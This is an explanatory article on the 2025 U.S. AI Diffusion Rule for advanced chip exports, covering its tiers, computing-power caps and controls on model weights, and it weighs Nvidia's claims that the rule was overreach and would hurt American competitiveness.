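# Nvidia's case against the Biden AI Diffusion Rule

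## What the AI Diffusion Rule would have required

The AI Diffusion Rule, a U.S. regulation issued in January 2025, would have required a government license to export advanced AI chips to any country, but waived or eased that requirement depending on the buyer, destination and order size. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export controls, released it one week before President Biden left office. The same day, Nvidia's vice president of government affairs, Ned Finkle, called the rule "misguided" and a "sweeping overreach". In May 2025, days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would repeal the rule, which was never enforced.

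Nvidia sells graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that perform huge numbers of multiplications at once. Training an AI model means adjusting billions of internal numbers until its outputs improve. Both training a model and running the finished one consist mostly of these multiplications, so AI developers buy GPUs by the tens of thousands. The US government had restricted their sale to China since October 2022.

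The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the rule as *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). It took legal effect on 13 January 2025 and appeared in the Federal Register two days later. Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply, and data-center operators had until 15 January 2026 to meet some of the heavier security conditions. But companies could use the new exemptions immediately, according to BIS's question-and-answer page, *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, and BIS began counting chips against each country's limit on 13 January.

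### Why BIS went beyond China

The rule followed two earlier sets of controls. In October 2022 BIS began to require a license for advanced AI chips bound for China, arguing that Chinese military and intelligence services could use even small numbers of them for weapons design, military planning and mass surveillance. In October 2023 it changed the technical thresholds and added other countries of concern. It also closed a gap by requiring a license for sales to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China or another arms-embargoed country, wherever the company put its data center.

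At the start of 2025, a shipment to Shanghai or to a Chinese firm's data center in Malaysia needed a license, but a shipment to a Polish company in Warsaw did not.

The rule went further partly to stop Chinese companies from getting restricted chips through other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) cited public reporting that Chinese companies had used subsidiaries in uncontrolled countries to buy them. Requiring a license everywhere would let officials examine any suspicious sale and see who held the chips. The rule was also meant to influence where the most powerful AI gets built. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said in the BIS press release *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025) that the rule would ensure that "frontier AI training infrastructure remains in the United States and closely allied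 countries".

These two aims would have affected buyers differently. Stopping diversion (the movement of legally exported chips to someone not allowed to have them) requires knowing where the chips are, but it is a much weaker reason to limit how many an honest Polish company may own. BIS argued that limits on quantity would also reduce diversion, but it set the largest company-level limits with the second aim in mind. It estimated how big a cluster of chips the most advanced models would need and set the limits about twelve months behind that.

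### Measuring chips by their computing power

A limit on quantity needs a unit, since one new chip may do the work of several old ones. BIS used total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is how many trillion times per second a chip can, at its theoretical peak, multiply two numbers and add the result to a third. The formula doubles this because the industry counts the multiplication and the addition as two operations, so "2 × MacTOPS" is usually the speed on the manufacturer's datasheet. Bit length is the size of the numbers the chip multiplies. If a chip handles several sizes, the highest resulting TPP counts.

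Nvidia's H100 chip powered many of the large AI clusters of the time. Nvidia's specification for the server version lists 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second, but that figure assumes "sparsity", a shortcut in which the chip skips zeros, and the rule excludes it. Without sparsity, the speed is half that, 1,979 trillion, which multiplied by 8 bits gives a TPP of 15,832. The 16-bit calculation gives the same result because the chip performs half as many operations on numbers twice as long. The license requirement began at a TPP of 4,800, or 1,600 for chips that packed enough performance into a small area, so the H100's TPP was more than three times the higher threshold.

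The rule's limits are written in total processing performance (TPP), but BIS evidently based them on numbers of Nvidia H100s, each rated at 15,832 TPP. The small-order limit of 26.9 million TPP equals about 1,699 H100s, and the country cap of 790 million equals about 49,899. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a fact sheet published the day the rule was released, gave the limits as 1,700 and 50,000 "advanced GPUs" without naming a model. Tom's Hardware's *US Commerce Department confirms harsh new AI export rules* gave them in H100s.

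The caps were fixed amounts of computing power through the end of 2027, so they would have covered fewer chips with each new, more powerful generation. Nvidia's B200, a newer chip than the H100, has a TPP of roughly 36,000. A country buying only B200s would have reached its cap at about 22,000 chips.

### The three tiers

Because the rule sorts countries by cross-reference to numbered supplements, commentators supplied the word "tier," which the rule itself does not use. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* is one of the commentaries that use it.

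Tier 1 was the United States and 18 partners: Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. A license exception (a standing permission to export if the parties meet set conditions) let companies there buy chips without a license or a cap. The buyer had to certify once that it would not pass the chips to outsiders, or rent them to outsiders for training the most advanced models. Sellers had to file that certificate with BIS only for buyers whose chips reached 253 million TPP, about 16,000 H100s. The exception also depended on ownership, so the German subsidiary of a Polish company could not use it.

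Tier 3 was Macau and the arms-embargoed countries, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. BIS kept its existing policy for this tier, under which applications faced a presumption of denial, as did those from any company with a parent in those countries.

All other countries fell into Tier 2, which was an odd mix. *Computational Resource Control*, from the Indian defence think tank MP-IDSA, pointed out that it included both Singapore and Yemen. It also included Poland, Switzerland, Israel and India. BIS gave every Tier 2 country the same default cap regardless of size or wealth, so India and Iceland could each import the same amount of computing power under license.

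A Tier 2 buyer could ordinarily get chips in two ways. For small orders, a license exception covered up to 26.9 million TPP per buyer per calendar year, which did not count against the country cap. Above that, the seller needed a license. BIS would presume approval until the chips licensed to that country since the start of 2025 totaled 790 million TPP. After that, it would apply a "policy of denial", stiffer wording than the presumption of denial it used for China. A government could double its country's cap to 1.58 billion TPP by giving the US government assurances about protecting the chips.

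(The text is untidy here. In the explanatory part, BIS describes a count by calendar year; in the operative part, the count is cumulative from 2025. The operative part is the one with legal force.)

### Validated end users

Buyers who wanted more chips had a third option under the rule, which was to seek advance approval as a validated end user. This is a data-center operator that accepts security and reporting conditions in return for easier access to chips. BIS had created this status for data centers in October 2024, and the new rule split it into two types.

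A universal validated end user had to have its headquarters in Tier 1. One approval would have let it build data centers anywhere outside Tier 3. It could put no more than 25 percent of its total AI computing power outside Tier 1 and no more than 7 percent in any one Tier 2 country, and an American company had to keep at least half in the United States. An American cloud company with the equivalent of a million H100s could have placed up to 250,000 in Tier 2 countries, with at most 70,000 in any one of them, and would have had to keep at least 500,000 in the United States.

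National status was open to companies based anywhere outside Tier 3 and covered one country at a time. Each company had an absolute ceiling in each country, which rose every quarter through 2025 and 2026. For a company based in Tier 2, the guidelines also required an arrangement between its government and the U.S. government, though elsewhere the rule says only that the United States "may" seek such assurances.

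According to the copy of the rule in AGORA, an archive of AI laws and policies (*AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)*, 2025), a validated data center had to meet the standard for the US government's own high-security cloud providers. Its server core could have no windows, and the center needed either a guard patrol around the clock or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response time. Its owner had to vet staff for past work with the Chinese state, remove Chinese-made AI chips from its supply chain, and report the location of every controlled chip twice a year. Applicants for national status also had to explain how they could prove that chips had not left the country, for instance by timing signals to nearby servers.

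Both kinds of operator would also have needed BIS's permission to train a model above the rule's frontier threshold in a Tier 2 country. The rule restricted how chips were used as well as how many a company could have, so a company with 320,000 chips in Warsaw would still have needed permission to train such a model on them, even though clusters of that size are built for that purpose.

| Limit | Applied to | TPP | In H100s, about |
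|---|---|---|---|
| Small-order exception | One buyer, per calendar year | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
| Country cap | All licensed sales to one Tier 2 country, 2025 to 2027 | 790 million | 50,000 |
| Country cap after a government agreement | The same | 1.58 billion | 100,000 |
| National validated end user, first quarter of 2025 | One company in one country | 633 million | 40,000 |
| National validated end user, 2027 | One company in one country | 5.064 billion | 320,000 |

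### One buyer, three orders

Before the rule, a Polish cloud company could buy any number of H100s for a data center near Warsaw without a license.

If a buyer in Poland orders 1,000 chips, the total is 15.8 million TPP, which is within the small-order exception. The seller must ship directly, since sales through distributors do not qualify, and must obtain a certificate that the buyer is still under its yearly limit. Because the shipment exceeds 3.2 million TPP (about 200 chips), the seller must also notify BIS beforehand. Neither party has to apply for a license, and the order does not count against Poland's cap. The White House expected the overwhelming majority of orders to qualify for this exception.

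An order of 10,000 chips comes to 158 million TPP, which requires the seller to apply for a license and attach a firm purchase order. BIS presumes approval as long as Poland has room under its cap. But this order uses a fifth of what Poland may import under license in three years, so the company's chances depend on how quickly its competitors applied.

An order of 100,000 chips, or 1.58 billion TPP, would have been twice the country cap. Even a doubled cap would have had room for it only if no one else in Poland had received a licensed chip. The ordinary route would therefore have been closed, and the company would have had to become a national validated end user. Its ceiling would then have been almost exactly 100,000 H100s in the last quarter of 2025 and about 120,000 in the next quarter. With approval, it could have had its chips by early 2026, outside the country cap.

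A customer in Poland could also have built nothing and rented computing power from an American cloud company with universal status. BIS confirmed that those chips would not have counted against Poland's cap either. For a Tier 2 customer in a hurry, renting might well have been the easiest way to get large amounts of computing power, and an American company would still have owned the chips.

### Control of model weights

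The rule also covered model weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model and remove its safeguards, and stolen weights are easier to move than stolen chips because they can be copied and sent anywhere. BIS therefore imposed a worldwide license requirement on the weights of closed models (those whose developers do not publish the weights) trained with 10^26 or more operations. Applications for recipients headquartered outside Tier 1 faced a presumption of denial. Companies from Tier 1 could store their weights in any country outside Tier 3 if the facility met the main security conditions.

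Under the counting method in BIS's technical note, training a simple network takes about six operations per parameter for each item of training data. By that formula, a model with one trillion parameters would reach 10^26 operations after training on about 17 trillion tokens, the word fragments that language models learn from.

The rule exempted open-weight models, which anyone can download. It also exempted any closed model less capable than the best open one, on the reasoning that nobody would bother to steal it, so the effective threshold would have risen as open models improved. Ordinary use over the internet was also unrestricted. A customer in Jakarta, for example, could have kept using an American chatbot.

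A capped country could in principle have crossed the threshold of 10^26 operations on its own in about two months by running 50,000 H100s in one cluster at 40 percent of their peak 16-bit speed. On paper, BIS addressed this by extending US jurisdiction to weights trained abroad on advanced chips subject to American export law. A developer in a Tier 2 country could have trained such a model at home but would have needed a US license to send it abroad.

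## The charge of overreach

Nvidia put Finkle's statement on its blog on 13 January 2025, one week before Donald Trump returned to office. It is seven paragraphs long and titled *NVIDIA Statement on the Biden Administration's Misguided 'AI Diffusion' Rule*.

Finkle wrote that the federal government had for decades "wisely refrained" from dictating how companies design and sell mainstream computers, and that the first Trump administration had laid the foundation for American success in AI. He said that companies and universities around the world now used AI built on American technology, and that the Biden administration was putting that progress at risk with an "unprecedented and misguided" rule. He called the rule a "200+ page regulatory morass, drafted in secret and without proper legislative review" and a "sweeping overreach" that would give bureaucrats control over how American companies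 design and market chips, computers and even software. He argued that, despite its "anti-China" presentation, the rule would do nothing for US security and would weaken American competitiveness. He ended by looking forward to "a return to policies that strengthen American leadership".

Finkle made claims about process and scope, competitiveness, and security, and some of these could be true even if others are false. Officials could follow every procedure and still hand a market to foreign rivals, or stop smugglers with a rule they adopted improperly. The claims about process and scope are the easiest to check because they can be compared with the statutes and the text of the rule, without a forecast.

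The tone was new for Nvidia. According to Goldman (2025), in *Nvidia lashes out at Biden's last-minute export controls on AI chips*, the company had usually left policy arguments to trade associations. It spent just $90,000 on lobbying in Washington in 2022 and $500,000 in 2023. As recently as December 2024, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, declined to criticize new controls on chipmaking equipment, saying that "interactions with the administration have been great".

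### The protest before the rule came out

Nvidia had already been objecting for days. On 8 January Bloomberg published the main features of the plan, including the country cap. Nvidia replied that a "last-minute rule restricting exports to most of the world" would threaten growth without reducing misuse (Hawkins and Leonard, *Biden to further limit Nvidia AI chip exports in final push*, 2025). The next day Finkle urged Biden in an emailed statement "to not preempt incoming President Trump" (Business Recorder, *Nvidia criticizes reported Biden plan for AI chip export curbs*, 2025). He also attacked the "extreme 'country cap' policy", which he said would affect mainstream computers and push the world toward other suppliers, according to The Edge Malaysia.

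Much of the industry agreed. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies, said the government should not rush out a change of this size during a presidential transition "without meaningful input from industry". It also wrote to Biden jointly with SEMI, which represents chip-equipment makers, according to Virtualization Review's *Nvidia Blasts Biden AI Move, Lauds Trump Actions*. *Nvidia exec says the AI chipmaker 'looks forward' to Trump's return* (Dangor, 2025) cites the New York Times as reporting that Microsoft and Oracle had lobbied against the rule alongside Nvidia. The Information Technology Industry Council, whose members include Amazon, Microsoft and Meta, went furthest when its president, Jason Oxman, asked congressional leaders on 12 January to overturn the rule if Trump did not.

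These companies all stood to lose sales or flexibility, and Nvidia earned more abroad than at home, but they could still be right about procedure.

### "Drafted in secret"

A federal agency ordinarily has to publish a proposed rule, collect comments and consider them before the rule binds anyone. BIS instead issued an interim final rule, which takes legal effect before the agency collects comments, so the public had no official draft to read before 13 January.

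The law allowed BIS to work this way. In the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, Congress exempted export-control rules from the general requirements for notice and comment and from the usual route for challenging an agency's decision in court. The exemption is in the U.S. Code section *Administrative procedure*. A 1979 law contained a similar exemption, but it also stated Congress's intent that officials publish export rules as proposals first "to the extent practicable". That passage survives in the U.S. Code section *Administrative procedure and judicial review*, but the 2018 section has no such sentence. Trump signed the 2018 Act during his first administration, which Finkle held up as the model.

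BIS had also issued three earlier chip rules as interim final rules, which it could enforce before the comment period closed, according to *Advanced Semiconductor Export Controls*, a report from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress.

Biden officials denied that they had shut industry out. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said her department had "taken pains" to consult companies and lawmakers, Export Compliance Daily reported, and Jake Sullivan described eight months of interagency meetings that took private-sector input into account. The White House cited ten months of engagement with industry, allies and members of Congress from both parties. When reporters asked whether the incoming Trump team had been consulted, Sullivan pointed to a "critical time window" in the competition with China (Fox Business, *Biden White House announces 'final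 rule' on AI chip exports*), which explains the hurry but not whether the team was consulted.

"Secret" is too strong a word for Nvidia to use, since the company knew enough about the rule to lobby against it and the press had the main numbers five days before publication. The trade association's narrower complaint, about a lack of *meaningful* input, is harder to dismiss, because officials could choose whom to meet and how much to show them. A Polish cloud company or a small American reseller had no draft to respond to unless someone leaked one.

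The comment period made up for some of this. BIS allowed 120 days, and The Washington Times (2025) cited the Office of the Federal Register as saying that one to two months is common, though complex rules can take six months or more. Raimondo said she fully expected the next administration to make changes in response. But comments were due on 15 May 2025, the same day exporters had to start complying. To fix a problem raised in the last comments, BIS would have had to postpone the rule or change it after companies had reorganized around it. BIS's docket had 67 comments when the period ended, according to its Federal Register entry (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025).

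### "Without proper legislative review"

Finkle did not say what review he meant. Congress normally passes a law that lets an agency write regulations, and does not vote on those regulations before they take effect. But it did keep two checks on rules like this one.

The 2018 Act requires the president to notify a Senate committee and a House committee before making any proposed change to the export regulations, and to explain the change. The committees can object but cannot veto it. The Congressional Review Act of 1996 provides a stronger check. An agency must send each new rule to both houses before it can take effect, and Congress then has 60 days to use special procedures to pass a resolution of disapproval. If the resolution becomes law, the rule is void. Oxman was asking Congress for this kind of help.

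Nvidia offered no evidence that officials had skipped either step. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision on a related question, called the AI Diffusion Rule "duly promulgated". This is only modest evidence, because GAO used the phrase in passing and had not investigated the point. The decision concerned the Trump administration's announcement in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. Commerce argued that the announcement was only an early step toward repeal. GAO concluded that it was itself a rule, which Commerce had to submit to Congress before it could take effect. On GAO's reading, the complaint about legislative review applied to the decision not to enforce the rule, which Nvidia had wanted.

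Some members of Congress had also wanted the government to use its control over chips more aggressively. A week before Bloomberg's report, the senior Republican and the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China wrote to Raimondo, describing foreign demand for American AI as a chance to pry companies and countries "out of Beijing's orbit". Their letter counts against the idea that the administration acted behind Congress's back, though it did not endorse the rule's text.

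### "200+ page" and "unprecedented"

The rule fills 41 pages of the Federal Register, which uses small type in three narrow columns. Finkle was writing before that version appeared, when readers had only the text that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had posted in advance. Such advance copies are usually double-spaced. A BIS copy of the printed text contains about 48,600 words, which would fill just over 200 double-spaced pages at 240 words per page, so Finkle's number is plausible.

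"Morass" is a matter of taste, but lawyers with no chips to sell had similar feelings. ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow*, a law firm's guide for clients, predicted a "compliance nightmare" from the uniform country cap. The firm also warned that simply working out where a company fitted into the framework could be difficult and costly. (Complicated rules are good business for export lawyers, but this one really was complicated.)

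Only parts of the rule were unprecedented. ArentFox Schiff described its controls on AI models as the first ever. The worldwide license requirement for advanced chips and the country cap were also new. The rest, including the chip thresholds and the advance approval of data centers, mostly extended existing BIS rules.

Even the division of the world into tiers had a precedent. In 1995 the Clinton administration sorted countries into four tiers and set different limits on the speed of the computers that American companies could sell to each without a license. This weakens Finkle's claim that the government had "wisely refrained" from interfering in computer sales. But those limits applied to each machine's speed, and a friendly country could buy as many machines as it liked. The Biden rule capped the total quantity of chips, and "unprecedented" fits that cap best.

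### "Mainstream gaming PCs"

Finkle's most concrete claim about the rule's scope was that it would control technology "already widely available in mainstream gaming PCs". That claim is easy to test on Nvidia's RTX 4090, then the fastest gaming card on sale.

Nvidia advertised the card at about 1,321 trillion 8-bit operations per second with sparsity, or about 661 trillion without it. The lower figure gives a TPP of roughly 5,285, just over the 4,800 threshold. Finkle's sentence is therefore literally true, since a gaming card with about a third of an H100's computing power fell into the same controlled category as the H100.

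The objection about gaming cards has little practical weight, because BIS had written an exception for them. The rule's text, as archived by AGORA, extends a license exception called Advanced Computing Authorized to almost the whole world. The exception covers chips above the threshold unless the maker designed or marketed them for data centers. A shop in Warsaw could have kept importing RTX 4090s without a license and without using up any of Poland's cap. PC Gamer's *Nvidia denounces Biden administration's 'rigged' and 'misguided' new AI chip export restrictions* named the newer RTX 5090 as the gaming card the rule would affect most. Nvidia was selling that card to gamers too, so the same exception would have covered it.

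"Mainstream" is also a stretch. BIS did not control gaming cards with a TPP below 4,800, and nearly all the cards gamers buy fall below that threshold.

The exception did not allow exports to China, Macau or other arms-embargoed countries, or to companies elsewhere whose headquarters or parent was in one of them. To supply those buyers, a seller had to use a different exception, which required notifying BIS at least 25 days ahead and getting its approval. That procedure predated the AI Diffusion Rule. Existing bans on particular buyers and uses also applied everywhere. The new burden on a distributor in a Tier 2 country was mostly paperwork: classifying the card, checking who owned the customer and recording both.

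The exception lends some support to another of Finkle's complaints, about government control over how companies design and market their products, because a product's legal treatment did depend on its marketing. Two cards with the same chip could face different rules if Nvidia sold one to gamers and the other to data centers. BIS did not tell Nvidia what to design, but it gave the company a reason to be careful about how it marketed its cards. The alternative was to license gaming cards as well, which Nvidia would have liked even less.

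### What "overreach" could mean

If "overreach" means that BIS exceeded its legal authority, the evidence is against Nvidia. The 2018 Act lets the Commerce Department list sensitive items and require a license to export them, and Congress did not limit that power to exports to hostile countries. The Trump administration later relied on the same Act for a chip-licensing rule, as described in the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips*. Nvidia's best legal argument would have been the Act's statement of policy, under which the government should use export controls "only to the extent necessary" for national security and foreign policy. Finkle did not make that argument, which would have been hard to win anyway, given how far Congress had shielded these rules from the courts.

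"Overreach" could also mean that governments should not intervene in markets this way at all. That seems closest to what Finkle meant when he wrote of "rigging" markets and of winning through competition. Whether that view is right depends on how much one trusts officials to steer an industry, which no document can settle. But the view does not match the policy Nvidia wanted restored, because Trump also cited national security when he restricted sales of American technology to China in his first term.

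Nvidia had a case that the rule went further than its aims required, though much depends on which aim is considered. Alan Estevez, the Commerce under secretary who oversaw BIS, defended the rule the day after its release by saying that the chip controls had always been about impeding China's ability to build powerful language models, according to The National's *US commerce official defends Biden's AI diffusion rules after Nvidia criticisms* (2025). The worldwide license requirement serves that aim far more directly than the country cap, which fits better with Sullivan's aim of keeping frontier training among close allies.

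The country cap was poorly targeted even for Sullivan's aim. If ten unrelated Polish companies had each bought 5,000 H100s under license, none would have had a cluster big enough to compete at the frontier, yet together they would have filled Poland's cap, and BIS would have reviewed an eleventh company's application under a policy of denial. BIS could reply that companies might pool their chips, that fewer chips in circulation means fewer to smuggle, and that the eleventh company could still apply for validated status or rent from an American cloud provider. These replies have merit, but they do not explain why a country's size did not affect its cap. The charge of overreach is much stronger against the cap than against the worldwide license requirement, but Finkle did not mention the cap in his statement, though he had in his email four days earlier.

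## The claim that the rule would weaken American competitiveness

In NVIDIA's statement, Finkle wrote that the rule threatened to "squander America's hard-won technological advantage" and was "already undercutting U.S. interests", although exporters did not have to comply for another four months. He named no Chinese rival, gave no market-share figure and did not explain how the rule would cause this damage.

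On 21 May 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told reporters at the Computex trade show in Taipei that the company's share of China's AI chip market had fallen from nearly 95 percent at the start of Biden's presidency to 50 percent, according to AFP's *Nvidia CEO Huang says US AI chip export controls a 'failure'* (2025). He called the controls on China a failure because they had given Chinese companies "the spirit, the energy and the government support" to develop faster. He also said the assumptions behind the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Trump administration had by then promised to repeal, had proved "fundamentally flawed". SiliconANGLE (2025) reported his argument that the United States had to "maximize and accelerate our diffusion, not limit it" to stay ahead.

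Neither man set the argument out in full, but it seems to run like this:

1. Buyers who cannot get enough Nvidia chips will look for other suppliers.
2. Chinese companies, above all Huawei, can supply them.
3. Buyers who move away from Nvidia's software will not come back.
4. Nvidia will earn less and therefore spend less on research.
5. The American lead in AI will shrink.

### China and Tier 2 are different markets

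Huang's market-share figures describe China, where the rule changed very little because BIS already presumed it would deny export licenses for restricted chips. The new limits fell mainly on Tier 2 countries such as Malaysia, India and Poland. Quartz, reporting Huang's remarks, nonetheless described the rule as limiting exports "most notably" to China.

The fall from 95 to 50 percent therefore can't be an effect of the AI Diffusion Rule. At most it is evidence of the harm export controls can do in general, but even then some of the decline may have had other causes, because Huang measured it from early 2021, well over a year before the first AI chip controls.

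For several years, Nvidia kept selling to China by designing weaker chips that stayed within the export limits. The last of these was the H20, a scaled-down H100. On 9 April 2025, the Trump administration told Nvidia that the H20 needed a license too. Nvidia (2025) reported that it had sold $4.6 billion worth of H20s that quarter, about 12 percent of its data-center revenue, and that it took a $4.5 billion charge for stock and orders that no longer had buyers. The company had earlier estimated the damage at $5.5 billion, according to *Jensen Huang blasts U.S. curbs on the sale of Nvidia chips* (Dyos, 2025). In June, Huang said that Nvidia would leave China out of its forecasts from then on, Fortune (2025) reported.

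US officials began to issue H20 licenses in July 2025, but sales did not recover. Nvidia recorded no H20 revenue from China that quarter, according to Fortune, and only about $50 million of H20 sales the next quarter. Large orders never arrived because of geopolitics and stronger Chinese competition, according to VectorShift's summary of Nvidia's earnings call. Huang valued the market Nvidia was missing at about $50 billion a year.

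In January 2026 BIS also stopped presuming denial of applications for the H200, a much stronger chip than the H20, and began reviewing them case by case. By May it had cleared sales to more than ten Chinese companies, but Beijing had not approved the imports, according to MLex's *Nvidia excludes China data center revenue from outlook amid H200 delay* (2026). The Next Web's *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China* (2026) reported that the first H200s reached China under the new licenses that summer. In its August filing, Nvidia (2026) said it had shipped only a fraction of what the licenses allowed. The chips had to pass through the United States for inspection, which triggered a 25 percent tariff that Nvidia could not pass on to its customers.

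The table sets these sales beside the data-center revenue in Nvidia's quarterly figures and later results.

| Quarter ending | Data-center revenue | H20 or H200 sales to China |
|---|---|---|
| 27 April 2025 | $39.1 billion | $4.6 billion |
| 27 July 2025 | $41.1 billion | None |
| 26 October 2025 | $51.2 billion | About $50 million |
| 26 July 2026 | $89.0 billion | Under 1 percent of data-center revenue |
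| 25 October 2026 | $107.6 billion | None assumed in the forecast |

Nvidia forecast revenue of about $130 billion for the following quarter, again with no data-center computing revenue from China, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026).

Nvidia's August filing listed $7.9 billion of revenue for the July quarter under "China (including Hong Kong)", but that figure could overstate the size of the Chinese market because the company sorts revenue by where its direct customer has its headquarters. If a Hong Kong company buys the chips and installs them in servers for a data center in Texas, Nvidia counts the sale under China.

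Nvidia's accounts divide its revenue among the United States, Taiwan, China and "Other". Chips that end up in a Tier 2 country such as Malaysia may be counted under the United States or Taiwan, because the company that first bought them is based there. The accounts therefore don't show how much business the AI Diffusion Rule put at risk, though they give a fair idea of what Nvidia lost in China.

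### Would capped buyers have gone elsewhere?

Nvidia had a commercial interest in predicting that the rule would weaken American competitiveness, which is a reason to check the prediction but doesn't make it wrong. Barath Harithas, who had no such interest, shared part of the worry in *The AI Diffusion Framework*, his analysis of the rule for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank.

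Harithas expected Malaysia to suffer most. Its data centers drew about 100 megawatts in 2023 and were on course to draw roughly 3,500 by 2027, according to projections he cited from the research firm SemiAnalysis. Nearly half of that capacity was designed for advanced Nvidia chips. The 50,000 H100s allowed under the default country cap would have drawn well under 100 megawatts, servers included. Larger operators could have sought validated status, but even American companies faced limits. Oracle's planned $6.5 billion investment in Malaysia would probably have exceeded the 7 percent limit for a single Tier 2 country.

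However, some of this demand was Chinese. Harithas noted that ByteDance, TikTok's owner, was expected to lease 628 megawatts there by 2027. US officials would hardly have seen losing that business as a drawback.

The share of the world market at stake was also fairly small, since the United States and its Tier 1 partners held more than three quarters of the world's AI data-center capacity, according to the figures Harithas used. He added that parts of the Middle East and Central Asia might even have gained from the rule, since every advanced chip sold there already needed a license and the rule would have let small orders through without one.

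Harithas did not find this decisive, arguing that telling a country it was never going to lead in AI is different from forbidding it to try. Governments had tolerated American controls aimed at China, and now they could see Washington using the same powers on them. Most commentators assumed that Tier 2 countries would either try to get into Tier 1 or drift toward China. Harithas described a "Third Way", in which a group of these countries would build their own mid-range AI systems, good enough to reduce their dependence on Washington.

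He also saw the rule's exemption for open-weight models as flawed because it gave Tier 2 developers a reason to publish their models instead of seeking export licenses. Publishing would bring them into the open-model community, where Chinese companies such as DeepSeek were the most prolific contributors.

This argument is better than Finkle's because it doesn't depend on buyers switching to Huawei immediately. Its weakness is that a bloc of, say, India, Malaysia and Poland would still have needed advanced chips, even though countries can write software and adapt open models without American permission. None of the three makes chips that can replace Nvidia's, so they would have had to buy within the American limits or find a Chinese seller.

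### Could Huawei have supplied them?

Harithas's own answer was "not in the short term". He put Huawei one to two generations behind in both chip performance and manufacturing.

Later estimates of output weaken Nvidia's argument further. Jeffrey Kessler, who ran BIS under Trump, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year and would deliver most or all of them inside China. None of those chips matched an H100, but even if all of them had, the year's production would have filled the default caps of only four Tier 2 countries. According to an analysis by the Council on Foreign Relations, a hundredfold increase in production by 2027 would still leave Huawei with less than half of Nvidia's output.

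The main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that feeds data to the processor. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power, estimated that Nvidia would have 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026. It expected that gap to narrow to 11 times by 2028 as Chinese production grew, but it expected Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory to widen from nearly 3 times to 9. Multiplying the two gaps gives Nvidia roughly 200 times Huawei's output of computing power in 2026 and about 100 times in 2028.

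Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, updated on 6 November 2026, describes a Huawei data center in Inner Mongolia with computing power equal to about 81,000 H100s. It is one of the largest in China, but Epoch AI put its capacity at only about 7 percent of that of the world's largest AI data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch AI projected that Horinger would grow to the equivalent of 141,000 H100s by early 2028.

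One reading of the Horinger figure helps Nvidia's case. The site already holds more computing power than the rule would have let an ordinary Tier 2 country import under license in three years. Huawei could have caused trouble for the United States without matching Nvidia, just by making up the shortfall in a few important countries. A determined Chinese government could probably have found the chips for that.

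Every chip sent abroad would have been one fewer for Chinese developers, though, and CFR expected China's shortage to worsen as demand grew. Good figures for Huawei's exports are scarce, but by Kessler's estimate the company had little or nothing to export in 2025. It could plausibly have made a few politically important sales, but it was implausible that it could supply most of Tier 2, at least before the caps were due to expire at the end of 2027.

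Export-control advocates also turned the competitiveness argument around. CFR calculated that three million H200s shipped to China in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029, and that Chinese companies could use it to build data centers abroad in competition with American ones. On that view, Nvidia's sales to China could help to create the foreign rival that the company warned about. (The licenses BIS granted covered far fewer chips, which Nvidia described as "small amounts".)

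### Would buyers who left have come back?

Programmers use Nvidia's chips through its software, CUDA. Switching to another company's chips means rewriting and retesting code and training staff, so a buyer that has already switched has little reason to pay for that work again to return. If a short-lived cap had led a whole country's developers to switch, the loss could have continued after the cap ended.

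But the difficulty of switching also discourages developers from leaving Western chips in the first place. Epoch AI judged that the software for Chinese chips was unstable, badly documented and full of bugs, and that Chinese developers would keep preferring Western chips for at least the next few years when they could get them. When they couldn't, they could still train on Chinese chips at a higher cost. In 2025 SemiAnalysis reported that DeepSeek was still running its models mostly on Western hardware and that using Huawei chips had delayed the training of its next model. But in December 2026 TechNode reported that DeepSeek said Huawei's newer Ascend 950 chips were handling substantial live traffic for one of its models.

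Nvidia's experience in China is the closest test of this claim. The US government closed the Chinese market to Nvidia and later partly reopened it, but the customers mostly did not return. That fits Huang's warning, but software was not the main obstacle. More than ten Chinese companies had American permission to buy H200s, but the Chinese government restricted the purchases.

It is harder to say whether the controls drove Beijing to do this. Huang thought they had spurred Chinese companies on and won them government support. SemiAnalysis noted that China had pushed Google out and built up its own internet industry long before anyone restricted AI chips. Both could be true, but China's experience is a poor guide to Tier 2 because Poland and Malaysia have no equivalent of Huawei to protect.

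### Would Nvidia have done less research?

Nvidia spent $7.1 billion on research and development in the quarter to July 2026, 64 percent more than a year earlier, while its licensed sales to China were close to zero. It also spent $19.7 billion buying back its own shares that quarter, so it could lose a good deal of foreign revenue before it had to cut its research budget.

Nvidia might not have lost much revenue under the rule. Cloud companies had sold out of computing capacity by late 2025, according to VectorShift's summary, and Nvidia was still reporting supply constraints in August 2026. When a company can sell everything it makes, a cap on sales to Malaysia mostly changes who gets the chips, and the next buyer might well be in the United States.

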